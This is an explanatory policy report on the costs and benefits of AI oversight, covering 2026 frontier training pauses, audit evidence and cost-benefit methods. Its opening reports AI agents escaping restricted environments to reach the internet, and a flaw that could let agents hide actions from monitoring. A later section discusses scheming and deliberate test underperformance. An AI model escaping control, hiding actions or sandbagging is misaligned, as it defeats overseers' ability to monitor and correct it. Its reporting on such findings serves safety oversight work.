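OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it barred internet access and had teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then repaired. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the pause may have made other companies' software safer.

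It is unclear whether OpenAI fixed enough. The model escaped in September even though OpenAI had already tightened its networks that summer. The new controls from the first pause may still have stopped other escapes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

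On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing earlier that month.

Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

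Anthropic has used its pause to repair more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. The pause has therefore moved staff toward safety work, whereas critics of oversight fear it will pull them away. But Anthropic chose to pause and could decide how to use its staff. Under a government order, those employees might have to spend their time preparing evidence for officials.

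Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

### What can these halts tell a regulator?

Short halts proved feasible in 2026. Anthropic withdrew a public model within hours, and OpenAI stopped and restarted frontier training twice. But the companies chose when and how to halt their own training, and presumably tried to limit the damage. A binding pause that began on a date set by officials would probably cause more disruption.

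A long or industry-wide pause would also remove the substitutes that limited the effects of these halts. Fable 5's users could still use Opus 4.8 and competitors' models. The halts were too short to test for a compute overhang, since at the growth rates used earlier, two weeks adds only about 5% to the compute developers could use for training. They also can't show whether researchers would leave for other countries or whether officials would refuse to end a pause.

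Regulators could have learned more about the harm prevented if they had had better records. Anthropic could have published the number of confirmed misuse attempts per million sessions on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 before, during and after the suspension. If attackers had switched models, attempts on Opus 4.8 would have risen when Fable 5 was suspended. Anthropic required Fable 5 customer data to be kept for 30 days, so a regulator may have had only until mid-July to ask for the earliest records. Reviewers could have measured the classifier's burden by counting the harmless requests in a random sample of those it blocked.

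More than 100 American organizations regained Mythos 5 for cyber defense on 26 June, while other Glasswing partners were still waiting. Weekly counts of the serious flaws each group found and repaired could have shown whether the waiting partners fell behind. The government did not choose the first group at random, so researchers would also have needed counts from before 12 June to check that the two groups had been repairing flaws at similar rates.

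## Can audits and reviews make AI less safe?

Audits and reviews can in principle make AI less safe by taking safety staff away from their work, leading people to trust a dangerous system, giving thieves more chances to steal a model, or pushing careful companies out of the market. Of these, only misplaced trust has much evidence, mostly from New York City, which has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

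### Time taken from safety work

No developer or regulator appears to have published measurements of the time or money companies spend complying with SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Claims that these laws take substantial resources from safety teams, or that the burden is trivial, are therefore guesses.

The argument that audits can make AI less safe is reasonable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent audits bring more interviews, document requests and follow-up work, which divert attention from safety and engineering. Its comparison of audit types suggests the problem would be worst when testing a model for dangerous abilities, which takes scarce AI safety specialists and can delay a release. Checking access controls and incident response mostly takes ordinary IT auditors, and checking who may approve a release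 takes little more than interviews and documents.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, on an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety claims. DeepMind's involvement was limited to clarifying one claim beforehand and having a chance to comment on a draft.

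Suppose a compulsory audit took four person-months of the developer's own safety staff. A team of 50 works 600 person-months a year, so it would lose less than 1% of its time to one audit and about 3% to four. A team of five would lose 7% to one audit and 27% to four. The lost staff time is therefore a serious objection to frequent audits of small developers but a weak one to an annual audit of a large developer. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most small developers. Some of the audit time also serves safety, because engineers who have to prove that a safeguard works may find flaws in it.

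Regulators are short of staff too. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had secured $4 billion from Amazon alone. The paper argues for collecting reports of harm after release, which costs less upfront than licensing or auditing. Even that can backfire if the duty to report is too broad, because officials may receive more poor reports than they can handle. The paper proposes starting with a requirement to report only severe, narrowly defined incidents.

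### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring or promotion tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

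The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They verified audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. A tool that produces a score is exempt if the employer gives the score no more weight than other factors and does not let it overrule them, so two companies can use the same software and only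 one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

The reports that employers publish are probably not typical. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Clients have reason to withhold a bad ratio, since anyone suing for discrimination could use it as evidence, while breaking the city law costs at most $1,500 per violation per day. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold.

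Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find and saw more bad results. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. They also found that many of the audits could not support a firm conclusion, mainly because 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The true selection rate for a group then lies between these limits:

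lowest: s ÷ (n + x)  highest: (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. In the example above, suppose another 50 people did not give their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be from 27% to 60%, and their impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case because the missing applicants would not all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

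Other weaknesses were legal. An employer may rely on pooled data that include few or none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor may also leave out particular periods if the report says so. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of real applicants, and in some of these the auditor had made up scores with a random-number generator. Even so, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and a software vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias.

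Enforcement did little to correct this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches at 32 companies, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

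This evidence does not show that the law increased discrimination. The reports probably reassured few applicants, since trained students struggled to find them. They are more likely to have misled employers, because a manager who has seen a clean report may be slower to question the software's rejections. Nobody seems to have measured whether that happens.

### When false assurance does net harm

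A weak audit isn't harmful merely because it misses things. Suppose it catches a share *d* of dangerous systems, and people become less careful with the ones that pass, so that each dangerous system it misses does *m* times as much harm as before. The audit increases total harm only if:

(1 − d) × m > 1

If the audit catches half of the dangerous systems, it causes net harm only if the missed ones do more than twice as much harm as they would have without it. If it catches only a tenth, an increase of just over 11% in the harm from missed systems is enough, so auditors should claim little on the basis of an audit that detects few dangerous systems.

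Frontier audits currently detect less than the word "audit" suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The second requires more access to confidential information and covers the whole company. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Today's best practice reaches the first level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote audits, which makes their candor about these limits more convincing.

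Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require, could describe a model that few people still use. If a developer cites an audit in court, as the California law allows, a judge would need to know which version of the model the auditor examined and how much the auditor accepted without checking.

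Checking a company's paperwork is especially likely to mislead. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it had failed to fix flaws it knew about. An auditor who read only the procedures could have given it a good report.

### Access and security

To reach the higher levels of assurance, auditors need to examine a model's internal workings, training records and security arrangements. The more people who have this access, the more routes a thief has to the model or the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the work:

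| Who does the audit | Independence | Knowledge | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who report to the board | Outsiders may suspect bias | Strong on the company's systems, weaker on audit methods | Low, because information stays inside |
| Employees and outside specialists together | Good, if the roles are clear | Strong on both | Medium, because employees can handle the most sensitive material |
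| An outside firm | Looks strongest, but the firm may also sell the company other services | Strong on audit methods, weaker on the company's systems | High, unless the company withholds information |

They prefer the mixed arrangement. An early example is METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets but made METR's conclusion only as reliable as those answers.

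Government auditors are another option. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk American industries. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and an accident could hurt outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. The researchers recommend that government experts do the AI tests that require access to a model's internals, and that private firms audit governance and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, but the AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget would have paid for only 50 people at $200,000 each.

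The security objection is based on how audits work rather than on a known case of an auditor leaking a frontier model. Audits can also improve security by exposing weaknesses, as METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI did.

Some safety tests in 2026 affected real organizations. A law that requires more testing should therefore also set conditions for doing it safely.

### Can strict standards drive companies out?

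A safety standard that costs too much can make a company withdraw its product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models mathematically how standards change what companies spend on safety. In this analysis, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to give the language model and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can then add their own training before they compete for customers.

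Everyone in the model tries to maximize profit. The firms pay for accidents through damaged reputations or fines. The provider doesn't, but it can charge more for a safer model. More training always makes accidents less likely, though each addition helps less than the last. The provider's training helps every firm at once, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. Each firm aims for a target level of safety and fills the gap the provider leaves:

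firm's own training = firm's target − provider's contribution (or zero, if the provider already exceeds the target)

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to made-up numbers, with a target of 100 and a provider that would contribute 30 without a rule.

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Firm's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Each firm's system must reach 80 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
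| Each firm's system must reach 130 | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Provider must contribute 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Provider must contribute 130 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Tsoy proves that neither kind of minimum lowers total safety investment as long as the companies stay in the market. A moderate rule for the provider makes it invest more, but total safety may stay the same because the firms cut back, as the fourth row shows. The rule can still save money, since the provider does once what each firm would otherwise have done separately. Total safety rises only when the standard exceeds what the companies would have reached on their own.

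Stricter standards also reduce profits, so if a standard is too strict, the firms may stop using the language model or the provider may leave the market. The economic model does not include an estimate of how strict a standard would have to be for this to happen in a real market. Tsoy notes that a subsidy for safety training would raise investment without this danger, although taxpayers would have to pay for it.

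Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to frontier AI. It has only one provider, so customers can't switch to a less careful one. It leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of economic welfare ignores accidental harm to the public. It also assumes perfect enforcement, which New York's experience suggests is far from being achieved. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one provider and one firm, gave a different result, in which weak safety rules could reduce investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. A legislator shouldn't rely heavily on either result until someone has tested it against a real market.

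One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still uses them elsewhere. Whether applicants gained depends on whether the company's human recruiters are fairer than its software, and no law requires employers to audit that comparison or publish the results.

### What outside checks have found

The DeepMind study shows what an outside check can add. DeepMind had published a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argued that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans to do this. Its tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

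Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight's loss was below the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses were well above it. An AI model with access to critical systems might likewise do great damage through one change that nobody checked properly.

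The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, described the oversight its staff would provide, or ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming on the tests. They showed that the evidence supported a narrower claim than the one DeepMind had made, which is a direct remedy for false assurance. They did not find that Gemini was dangerous. There is no sign yet that DeepMind changed anything in response, and it is unclear whether the company used the safety case to decide on release.

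Older industries provide less evidence that audits work than one might expect. Stein and colleagues describe who audits aircraft and company accounts, but they did not measure whether the audits prevent crashes or fraud. In the best-known audit failure, Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

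Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported that factories met the pollution standard when they didn't. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a randomized trial in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

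### Designs under which audits help

The Gujarat trial suggests that a regulator should assign the auditor and control the fee. The FRONTIER Act would instead have developers hire their own auditors, who would risk losing a client by being strict. California's conflict-of-interest rules reduce the pressure to be lenient but don't remove it. An AI regulator could appoint auditors from an approved pool, as Stein and colleagues suggest, and have other experts repeat a sample of the tests.

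The law should also make clear who has to be audited. New York let employers decide whether they had to be, and nobody can now tell who is breaking the rules. The frontier laws and bills do this better because they mostly rely on computing power, revenue or spending, which officials can check.

Audit reports should state which version of a model the auditor tested, what the auditor could not see and which changes would invalidate the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when such a change occurs. That would stop a developer from citing an old pass for a new model.

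How often a company is audited should depend on what the audit covers. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits suitable for a company's decision-making and its more stable security controls. Model tests go out of date much faster, but repeating the DeepMind exercise for every release would be hard because it took three months, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. They suggest shorter checks of six to eight weeks when a new risk emerges, which would also take less of the safety team's time.

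Finally, companies should have to send every audit to the regulator, including unfavorable ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive because some New York employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. For frontier models, the regulator could keep the full report confidential and publish a summary that leaves out anything useful to a thief. Barrett and colleagues worry that public criticism will discourage developers from publishing their safety cases. Requiring developers to submit their safety cases would make it harder to withhold them.

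## Why are the harms of oversight hard to count?

The harms of oversight are hard to count because most of them are benefits that never occurred, such as a diagnosis that a delayed tool would have made. The harms that oversight prevents don't occur either, so missing records can make a rule look better or worse than it is. Researchers can still measure some indirect harm after a rule takes effect if someone kept the right records beforehand.

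### Named and statistical victims

When a product injures someone, we can usually identify the victim. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and California acted within weeks. Halting Waymo's service for a year would probably lead to several hundred more injury crashes, but nobody hurt in one of them could know that a robotaxi would have avoided it. Economists call these people statistical victims because we can estimate how many there are but can't identify them.

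In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that strangers will send money to a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation. He added that few people are moved when they hear that, without a new tax, the local hospitals will get worse and slightly more patients will die.

Later experiments suggest that sympathy explains only part of this. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 of these experiments in 2016 and found that people help a single identified victim only slightly more than a group or statistical victims (a correlation of about 0.05). Most of the experiments concerned charity, but in regulation an identified victim, unlike a statistical one, can also sue or testify to a legislature.

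The difference appears only after the decision. When officials approve a product, they can't name the people it will hurt or the people a delay would hurt.

### The "invisible graveyard"

Some critics of slow drug approval say it fills an "invisible graveyard" with patients who die waiting, and they blame officials' incentives. Congress and the press blame officials who approve a dangerous drug, but hardly anyone complains when they delay a good one. The critics argue that officials protecting their careers will therefore demand more evidence than patients would want. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion article, applies this argument to AI. It warns that delaying a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a treatment, because one model has so many uses, but it doesn't estimate the damage.

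The drug thresholds that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated only partly support the argument. Fear of blame could explain why the FDA's standard came out too strict for most deadly diseases, but not why it came out too lenient for diabetes and some other common ones. Using one threshold for every disease explains both errors better.

Officials also face pressure to approve. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental treatments. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the protest as evidence of excessive caution, but the protest also shows that the victims of delay can be highly visible. The FDA later created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

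Deadlines can push officials the same way. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a serious new warning. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that patient groups had campaigned for, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted to accept the more favorable of the two main trials as primary evidence that it worked. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

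The White House has pushed for speed in AI. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Chief of staff Susie Wiles then distanced the president from the idea and promised to empower innovators instead of bureaucracy.

A company that loses sales during a delay will complain loudly, so the people who would have benefited from its product have a powerful ally. It will complain less about delays to uses that earn it little, such as help with a rare disease. Officials are therefore likely to move too slowly when the people who would benefit are scattered, and too quickly when a company or patient group is well organized.

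### What would have happened anyway?

Nobody observes what a delayed product would have done. Suppose a review holds back a diagnostic tool for a year, and the tool could save 100 lives a year. If the developer needed five of the 12 months to finish the tool anyway, the tool had a 60% chance of working in practice, and half of the patients could have used an equally good rival, then the review accounts for 100 × 7/12 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 18 expected deaths, rather than 100.

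Advocates often skip these corrections. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* illustrates the length of FDA delays with an estimate that a typical drug takes 10–15 years from discovery to registration. A company would need many of those years to develop and test the drug even without a regulator. The article also cites the years when the FDA had approved the heart drug propranolol, but not for high blood pressure or angina. American doctors are allowed to prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA hasn't approved, so some patients with high blood pressure or angina probably received it.

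Comparisons between whole economies have the same weakness. In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (Cato Institute, 2025), Joshua Levine notes that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and only three are European. He calls European regulation "a key culprit". But Google and Amazon date from the 1990s, long before the rules he criticizes. European start-ups also have less venture capital and must sell in many languages. The comparison can't show how large the gap would be if Europe had American rules.

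Counting only delayed products can also understate the harm. A developer that expects a slow review may never start a project, which leaves no application or delay to measure. Levine counts these missing projects as the long-run harm of regulation. Researchers have to estimate them indirectly, for example from a fall in the number of new products.

### Prevented harm and missing records

The people oversight protects are just as hard to find. Some Americans born around 1960 have healthy limbs because the FDA didn't approve thalidomide, but none of them can know it. A precaution that works can also look pointless. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to stop computers from misreading the new year's date. Few systems failed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary.

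Harm may also move to places that nobody is watching. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies respond to AI rules by shifting risk to less visible firms and uses, so a regulator sees harm fall while it rises elsewhere. The claim is plausible, but Paz gives no data, and researchers can test it only if someone first predicts where the harm will go.

AI incident databases are little help in counting these harms. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, lists events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. If a patient dies because a hospital is still waiting for a tool to pass review, the death isn't listed, because no AI system was involved. Flaws that reviewers find before release usually aren't listed either. The database therefore omits both the harm from delay and much of the benefit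 of review, so we can't tell from a rising number of entries whether a rule is worthwhile.

For the worst risks, there may be no events to count. Suppose some kind of AI catastrophe would happen once every 50 years on average, and a rule halves that rate. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 82% without the rule and 90% with it. A decade without one is therefore almost no evidence that the rule worked, or that it was unnecessary. Near misses happen more often, so they could show an effect sooner, but only if they have the same causes as the catastrophes.

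### Who knows what compliance costs?

Developers know how much time and money they spend on compliance, but they also have an interest in what the public believes about it. A company that opposes a rule gains from a high estimate, while a large company may prefer a low one if the rule would burden its smaller rivals more. For example, outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim that its summer pause had been costly.

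Officials have overestimated the cost of regulations more often than they have underestimated it. A 2000 study by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared official forecasts with later results for 28 regulations, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for three. The main reason for the overestimates was that the rules often achieved less than officials had expected, so the forecasts of benefits may also have been too high.

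Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, points out that many complaints about AI safety bills apply to any law. All laws contain some vague terms, all regulators have limited staff, and any fixed burden is harder on a small company. Such a complaint is evidence against a particular rule only if it includes an estimate of how much worse that rule is than others.

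Salib also wrote in June 2025 that stifled innovation was "a possible risk, but not a present one." No American state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk at the time, so his remark can't show that the laws passed since then are harmless.

### Is a lost benefit a harm?

Some people deny that regulators harm anyone by delaying a benefit. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper on when to launch a superintelligence, a critic of AI regulation wrote that if they died of cancer because someone had blocked a cure, that person would have harmed them. A defender of regulation replied that people sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure.

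The critic answered that governments use force, like someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. The defender agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but argued that force isn't the reason, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient. The defender added that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the patients a later discovery might have saved.

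By the end, the defender accepted that a person who dies has suffered a harm, but blamed the disease rather than the regulator. People demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms than for one that fails to help, so the word "harm" puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation. The critic admitted that their case for speed depended largely on AI risk being low.

Philosophers often say that an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. By this test, delaying a cure harms patients. But so does a neighbor who decides against giving you a car harm you, which few people would accept. One response is to count a failure to help as harm only when there was a duty to help. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues instead that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative people have in mind. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard view against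 him, partly because courts need a definite answer when someone sues for an injury.

A legislature that compares total deaths with and without a rule doesn't have to decide whether delay causes deaths, because it counts every death equally. The question matters if the legislature gives more weight to deaths that a product causes than to deaths that a delayed product would have prevented. Suppose a review prevents 20 deaths from a faulty system but leads to 30 by delaying a good one. With equal weights, the review does net harm. If each death from the faulty system counts more than 1.5 times as much as a death from the delay, the review is justified.

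It is unclear whether a regulator should use such a weight. The developer of the faulty system would cause those 20 deaths, and a regulator that approved the system would only have failed to prevent them, whereas blocking the good system would be the regulator's own act. The case for calling a loss a harm is also stronger when an order takes away something people already have, as the Fable 5 suspension did, than when it delays something new.

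### What researchers can measure

When places adopt a rule at different times, researchers can compare how outcomes change where it applies and where it doesn't yet. Suppose the share of hospitals that use a diagnostic tool rises from 30% to 35% in a state with compulsory review, and from 30% to 45% in a similar state without it. The review appears to have lowered adoption by ten percentage points. This method suits rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, but works badly for frontier models. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so New York's law may change what people in Texas can use.

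Application and launch dates can help show how much of a delay comes from the regulator's review. If a developer launches a system in one country in March and in another in September, but applied to the second country only in July, that country's review took at most two months of the six-month delay. The developer may have applied late for commercial reasons or because the application took months to prepare, so researchers also need to know when the developer began preparing it.

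Time logs can also measure how much safety staff time an audit diverts. Suppose an audit takes a safety team 400 hours. If the team spends 150 of them on tests it would have run anyway and 50 on repairing a flaw the auditor found, the audit has diverted the other 200 hours from safety work. Staff who know the purpose of the log may exaggerate, so an outsider should check a sample against calendars and documents.

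These comparisons all work better with records from before the rule began, which nobody can reliably recreate later. A legislature can require those records in the law and name in advance the results evaluators will compare, so that neither side can later choose the measure that suits it. Illinois, for example, could use 2027 to record how safety teams spend their time before its audits begin in 2028.

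### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate its harm to app users, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. Users lost little from this, because the apps that left around that time accounted for only about 3% of total use.

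Most of the estimated loss comes from apps that nobody launched. After the law took effect, the number of new apps fell by 47%, and use of new apps fell by 45% after allowing for growth in the number of Android users. Use would have fallen much less if developers had been able to tell which apps would succeed, because they would have given up only the bad ones. Janßen and colleagues therefore assumed that the missing apps would have been as popular as the others. They removed 47% of apps at random from a model of the market before the law, and let users switch to similar apps.

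In the long run, the model's users lost 32% of their consumer surplus, which is the value they get from apps beyond what they pay. The result varies with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus | Loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 32% | $29 |
| A third of apps missing instead of 47% | 20% | $18 |
| Developers can partly predict which apps will succeed | 17.5% | $16 |
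| Apps are much closer substitutes | 13% | $12 |

The paper gives the first dollar figure, and the other figures are proportional to it. All of them are rough because the team had no reliable way to measure how users respond to prices.

The main estimate leaves out the gain in privacy, which was the purpose of the law. New apps asked for less sensitive data after the law took effect, although this trend had already started. Janßen and colleagues used two earlier studies to value this change at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user per year. The higher figure offsets about 39% of the loss in the main estimate, but almost all of it if apps are close substitutes. Neither figure includes other benefits of the law, such as the right to have a company delete personal data.

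It is also unclear how much of the change the law caused. The team looked for a comparison group outside Europe and didn't find one. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues infer that the law affected developers around the world, but the figures would look much the same if something else had removed the apps.

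Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google's own rules helped cause the loss of apps from its store around the time the privacy law took effect. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones. The store lost about 117,000 apps in a single day in late March, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop. Apps that requested sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to disappear. The privacy law could explain this, but so could Google's removal of apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

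The Oxford response is stronger for the apps that disappeared than for those that were never launched, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies didn't apply. The estimated loss to users comes from missing new apps, so the response weakens that estimate less than it first appears to. However, the number of new apps had begun to fall in both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or the app market may have been slowing down anyway.

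The team's survey of 650 German developers in October 2019 is more direct evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the losses, but respondents may also have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway. Google could resolve part of the dispute by publishing how many apps it removed itself and how many the developers withdrew.

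## How can a proposed AI oversight rule be assessed?

An analyst can assess a proposed rule with the scenario method that health agencies used for vaccines. The result is a condition, such as "the rule does more good than harm if it removes at least a quarter of the risk". A condition is more useful for AI than a single verdict, because estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ by a factor of ten or more.

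### A 90-day review

Suppose a government requires every frontier model to pass a 90-day review before release. For each model, the net benefit of the review in expected lives is:

e·q·H − (T/365)·B − K

The first term is the harm the review prevents, where q is the chance that the model would cause a serious harm without the review, H is the number of people that harm would kill, and e is the share of the expected harm that the review removes. The second term is the harm from delay, where T is the delay in days and B is how many more lives a year the new model would save than the one already in use. K is all other indirect harm, such as displacement or false assurance.

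All the numbers in this example are invented. A serious harm would kill 1,000,000 people, and the new model would save 1,000 more lives a year than the old one. A 90-day delay therefore costs 90/365 × 1,000, or about 247 lives. The review breaks even when:

e = [(T/365)·B + K] ÷ (q·H)

| Chance of serious harm (q) | Other indirect harm (K) | Expected deaths without review (q·H) | Deaths the review causes | Share of harm it must remove |
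|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 247 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 247 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 747 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 247 | Cannot break even |

In the last row, even a perfect review would prevent only 100 expected deaths while the delay would cause 247, so better reviewers couldn't eliminate the net harm. The government would have to shorten the review to less than 37 days or apply it only to more dangerous models.

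The chance of serious harm, q, affects the result most because it is the most uncertain number. A legislature can halve the break-even share by halving the review's length, but a tenfold disagreement about q changes it tenfold. If the review removes half the expected harm and K is zero, it does more good than harm when q is above about 1 in 2,000.

The other indirect harm, pushing some work to less careful developers, can matter as much as the delay. If the review raised the chance of the same disaster elsewhere by 1 in 2,000 in this way, that alone would make K equal to 500. If officials wrongly held back 5% of safe models for an extra year, K would rise by only about 50.

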